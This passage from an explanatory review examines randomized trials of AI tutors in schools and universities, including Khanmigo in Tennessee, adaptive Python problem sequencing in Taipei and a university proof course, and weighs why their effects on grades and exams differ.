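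The paper also has two versions. The October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the same-course grade estimate in its abstract and suggests that a tutor "may displace" other learning activities. The other version has "access" in its title, adds the weaker estimate for all courses and changes "displace" to "reduce". These changes partly address Bartanen's objections, whether or not he prompted them.

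### A middle-school study by the same researcher

Liu released a more encouraging study at the same time, to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. According to Barshay, in 2025–26 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. Teachers chose the problems and could upload their own. The tutor gave step-by-step help by text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud, through a cartoon version of the student's teacher.

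Students who solved at least two problems a week in Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half of the students reached that level, though as a rule of thumb only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Two problems a week is a low threshold, however, and only 6% of students used Goblins for the half hour a week that developers more commonly recommend.

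The two studies, whose results Barshay calls opposite, make different kinds of comparison. The Maryland estimate compares everyone offered a tool with everyone who wasn't, while the Goblins estimate compares students who practiced more with students who practiced less. Students who do math problems every week would probably score higher with almost any software, as Barshay also points out. The organization that commissioned the Goblins study hopes to fund a randomized trial.

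### Two years of Khanmigo

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that withholds answers. The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, where students below grade level attend small-group mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practicing on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual mix of teacher-led work, worksheets and other mathematics software without a chatbot.

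The sessions were compulsory, so students couldn't avoid the software as they could in Maryland. Assignment to Khan Academy and Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 SD over a school year. The gain was 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practiced more. Some students left the remedial sessions as they improved. The implied gain for a student who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 SD.

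The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't isolate the tutor's contribution. Oreopoulos and Low instead compare their result with earlier estimates of how much students gain per hour of practice on Khan Academy without AI, and find the two similar. Those estimates didn't come from randomized trials. Still, the tutor probably added little, because students seldom used it:

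- 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once.
- The typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practiced.
- The typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
- 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Khan Academy's own product experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because most of them compared versions of Khanmigo in conversations that students had already started.

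It is unclear why students so rarely asked for help. Some may not have known what to ask, and others may have avoided Khanmigo because they expected more questions instead of an answer. Testing the second explanation would require a group whose tutor gave answers freely. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by default, and it later redesigned the product so that Khanmigo starts on its own during practice. That redesign reached schools after the trial ended.

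A shorter experiment in the same district tested whether requiring students to use an AI tutor after mistakes would help. Access to the tutor improved accuracy on the next question, but the effects on a test a week later were small and imprecise. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most promising delayed results when the AI was part of a practice routine that aimed for three correct answers in a row. Those gains were only marginally significant and were mainly on material the students had practiced.

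### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

Chung and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, ran a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei. The students had a strong reason to finish the work because the course led to a government-endorsed certificate they could use in college applications. To earn it, they had to complete the homework for ten modules and pass a written exam in person, without AI.

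Every student had the same chatbot beside the practice problems. It had instructions to avoid giving answers until the student had shown substantial effort. In one published exchange, a student who doesn't know how to test whether a number is odd gets a hint about remainders. When the student demands the answer, the chatbot asks what they have tried. Our binary search student has already made a serious attempt, so this chatbot might reveal the fix fairly soon. Students also had to solve each problem before moving on, and the software blocked copying and pasting.

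The researchers randomly assigned individual students to one of two ways of ordering the problems. Half got a fixed sequence that ran from easy to hard. For the others, software chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels:

1. It kept many guesses about the student's starting level, speed of learning and highest attainable level.
2. After each problem, a language model estimated how many serious attempts the student had made and judged the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. The software gave more weight to the guesses that best fit this evidence.
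3. It simulated many possible sequences of future problems, found the one that should teach the student most, and assigned the first problem in it.

Older systems of this kind often record only whether an answer is right or wrong. That works badly for programming, because students rarely get a program right the first time and would all look like failures. The conversations and code edits show much more, such as whether a student is making progress by changing what the program does or only adjusting the spacing.

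Students who got the adaptive sequence of problems scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam. Both groups had a chatbot that withheld answers, so the trial tests only the order of the problems. It can't show whether the chatbot helped or whether withholding answers made a difference.

The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Chung and colleagues excluded the rest, mainly for dropping out, suspected cheating or taking a version of the program that wasn't comparable. Students left the two groups at similar rates, so the exclusions are less likely to have created the difference. A rough calculation from the number of students gives a margin of error of about ±0.14 SD before adjusting for earlier scores, so the true gain could be very small or close to 0.3 SD.

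Chung and colleagues cite some estimates that equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling. The organization behind the Goblins study equated 0.11 SD with about three months. Such conversions vary too much to be very useful.

The researchers' analysis suggests that the adaptive sequence worked by keeping students more engaged. This is plausible, since a student who keeps getting problems that are too easy or too hard may stop trying. But the researchers randomized the sequence, not engagement, so this explanation is less certain than the exam result.

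### Better homework, same exams

Kenneth Koedinger, who helped name the assistance dilemma, is among the researchers behind a trial in a university course on mathematical proofs. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, gave students two tools based on language models:

- A chatbot answered mathematics questions with guiding questions and partial hints. It had instructions not to give direct answers.
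- A proof reviewer compared the student's draft with the instructor's solution and highlighted weak passages. Students had to write a proof before using it and couldn't reply to its comments.

The researchers randomly assigned 155 students to get both tools after either the first or the second midterm exam. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher (0.3 to 5.1) than the second group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. The gap closed when the second group also got access.

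However, the group with early access scored 2.3 points lower on the second midterm, which students took without AI. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The p-value implies an interval from about −5.4 to +0.7 points, so the tools may have lowered exam scores but probably didn't raise them by more than a point. Students could paste homework drafts into the reviewer and correct them before submitting, which may account for much of the homework gain.

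Two people independently checked 80 randomly chosen sessions and agreed that the chatbot had withheld the answer in every one, even though some students kept pressing for a solution. So a tutor can consistently withhold answers and still not improve exam scores.

Students who used the chatbot more between the second and third midterms, when everyone had both tools, did worse on the next exam. An extra 100 messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower, after adjusting for the previous midterm and students' confidence in their own ability. Use of the proof reviewer was not associated with lower scores. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the chatbot caused the lower scores, because struggling students used it more. They suggest comparing the reviewer alone with both tools together to show whether the chatbot adds any benefit.

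### Why the results differ

Low use is a good explanation for Khanmigo's small effect, because a tutor can't do much for students who seldom talk to it. But low use should push an effect toward zero, so it makes the large negative estimates from Maryland harder to explain.

Displacement could produce a negative effect, and some of the Maryland evidence fits it. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users to report asking instructors fewer questions about the course and sending fewer emails. Students lose nothing if they no longer need to email an instructor to ask when an assignment is due, but skipping a quiz or a discussion is more serious. However, displacement should mostly affect students who used the assistant, and there were too few of them to account for a 0.90 SD drop in participation.

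By contrast, UMass Amherst reports on a small comparison in which students with access to AI participated more in class. An economics professor encouraged one section of 29 students to use tools such as ChatGPT, with guidance, and barred the tools in another section of 28. Exam scores and final grades did not measurably differ. With only two sections, the higher participation could have many causes, but the comparison at least shows that access to AI doesn't always reduce class discussion.

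How closely the tutor is tied to the coursework explains more. In Taipei, the chatbot came with problems that students had to solve, and in Arizona, teachers chose what students worked on. Maryland instructors added an assistant to courses that could run without it, and most students ignored it. Software can also create this tie by contacting students first. *Let's Chat* describes an experiment in which a chatbot without generative AI sent messages to students in large undergraduate courses. The messages raised final grades and led students to use more human academic support, such as tutoring.

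However, linking the tools to coursework isn't enough on its own. Students in the proof course used the tools for assigned homework and still did no better on exams. The Taipei trial doesn't test whether this link helps, because both of its groups had it.

These trials can't settle whether withholding answers helps over a term, because none of them randomly varied how much the tutor withheld. Maryland's assistant mostly gave answers, which is some reason to credit withholding for the better results elsewhere. But Khanmigo withheld answers and probably added little to ordinary practice, and the proof-course chatbot always withheld them and didn't raise exam scores. The proof course suggests also testing whether it helps to require a written attempt before the student gets any feedback.

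### Trials still to report

A registered trial could help separate displacement from the other explanations. In *AI Tutor in the Business Economics Classroom*, Lau (2026) plans to give business students a tutor instructed to guide their learning. The trial will randomly vary how many emails encourage each student to use the tutor, and will track students' grades and their use of the tutor and other learning resources. Because it randomizes individual students in one class, differences between instructors can't distort the result.

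The largest trial is in Estonia, whose national learning app has had poor early ratings. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and a Stanford University research group to study nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The researchers will use three kinds of measures:

- Software will find moments in students' conversations when they are learning something, then grade whether the student reached their goal and whether the AI taught well.
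- Other graders will follow the same student over time and look for changes in persistence, motivation, recall and the ability to plan and check their own work.
- Standardized tests before, during and after access will measure critical thinking, creativity and memory.

OpenAI had no results when it announced the study in March 2026 and still reported none on learning in November.

The first two measures come from conversations with the AI, so they can't be used to compare students who have it with students who don't. The standardized tests can, though OpenAI plans to deliver them through ChatGPT. Memory or creativity may also change little in a few months, even if students learn a lot of chemistry. Scores on ordinary school exams, taken without the app, would be more useful to teachers. OpenAI says it can include exam scores where its partners provide them.
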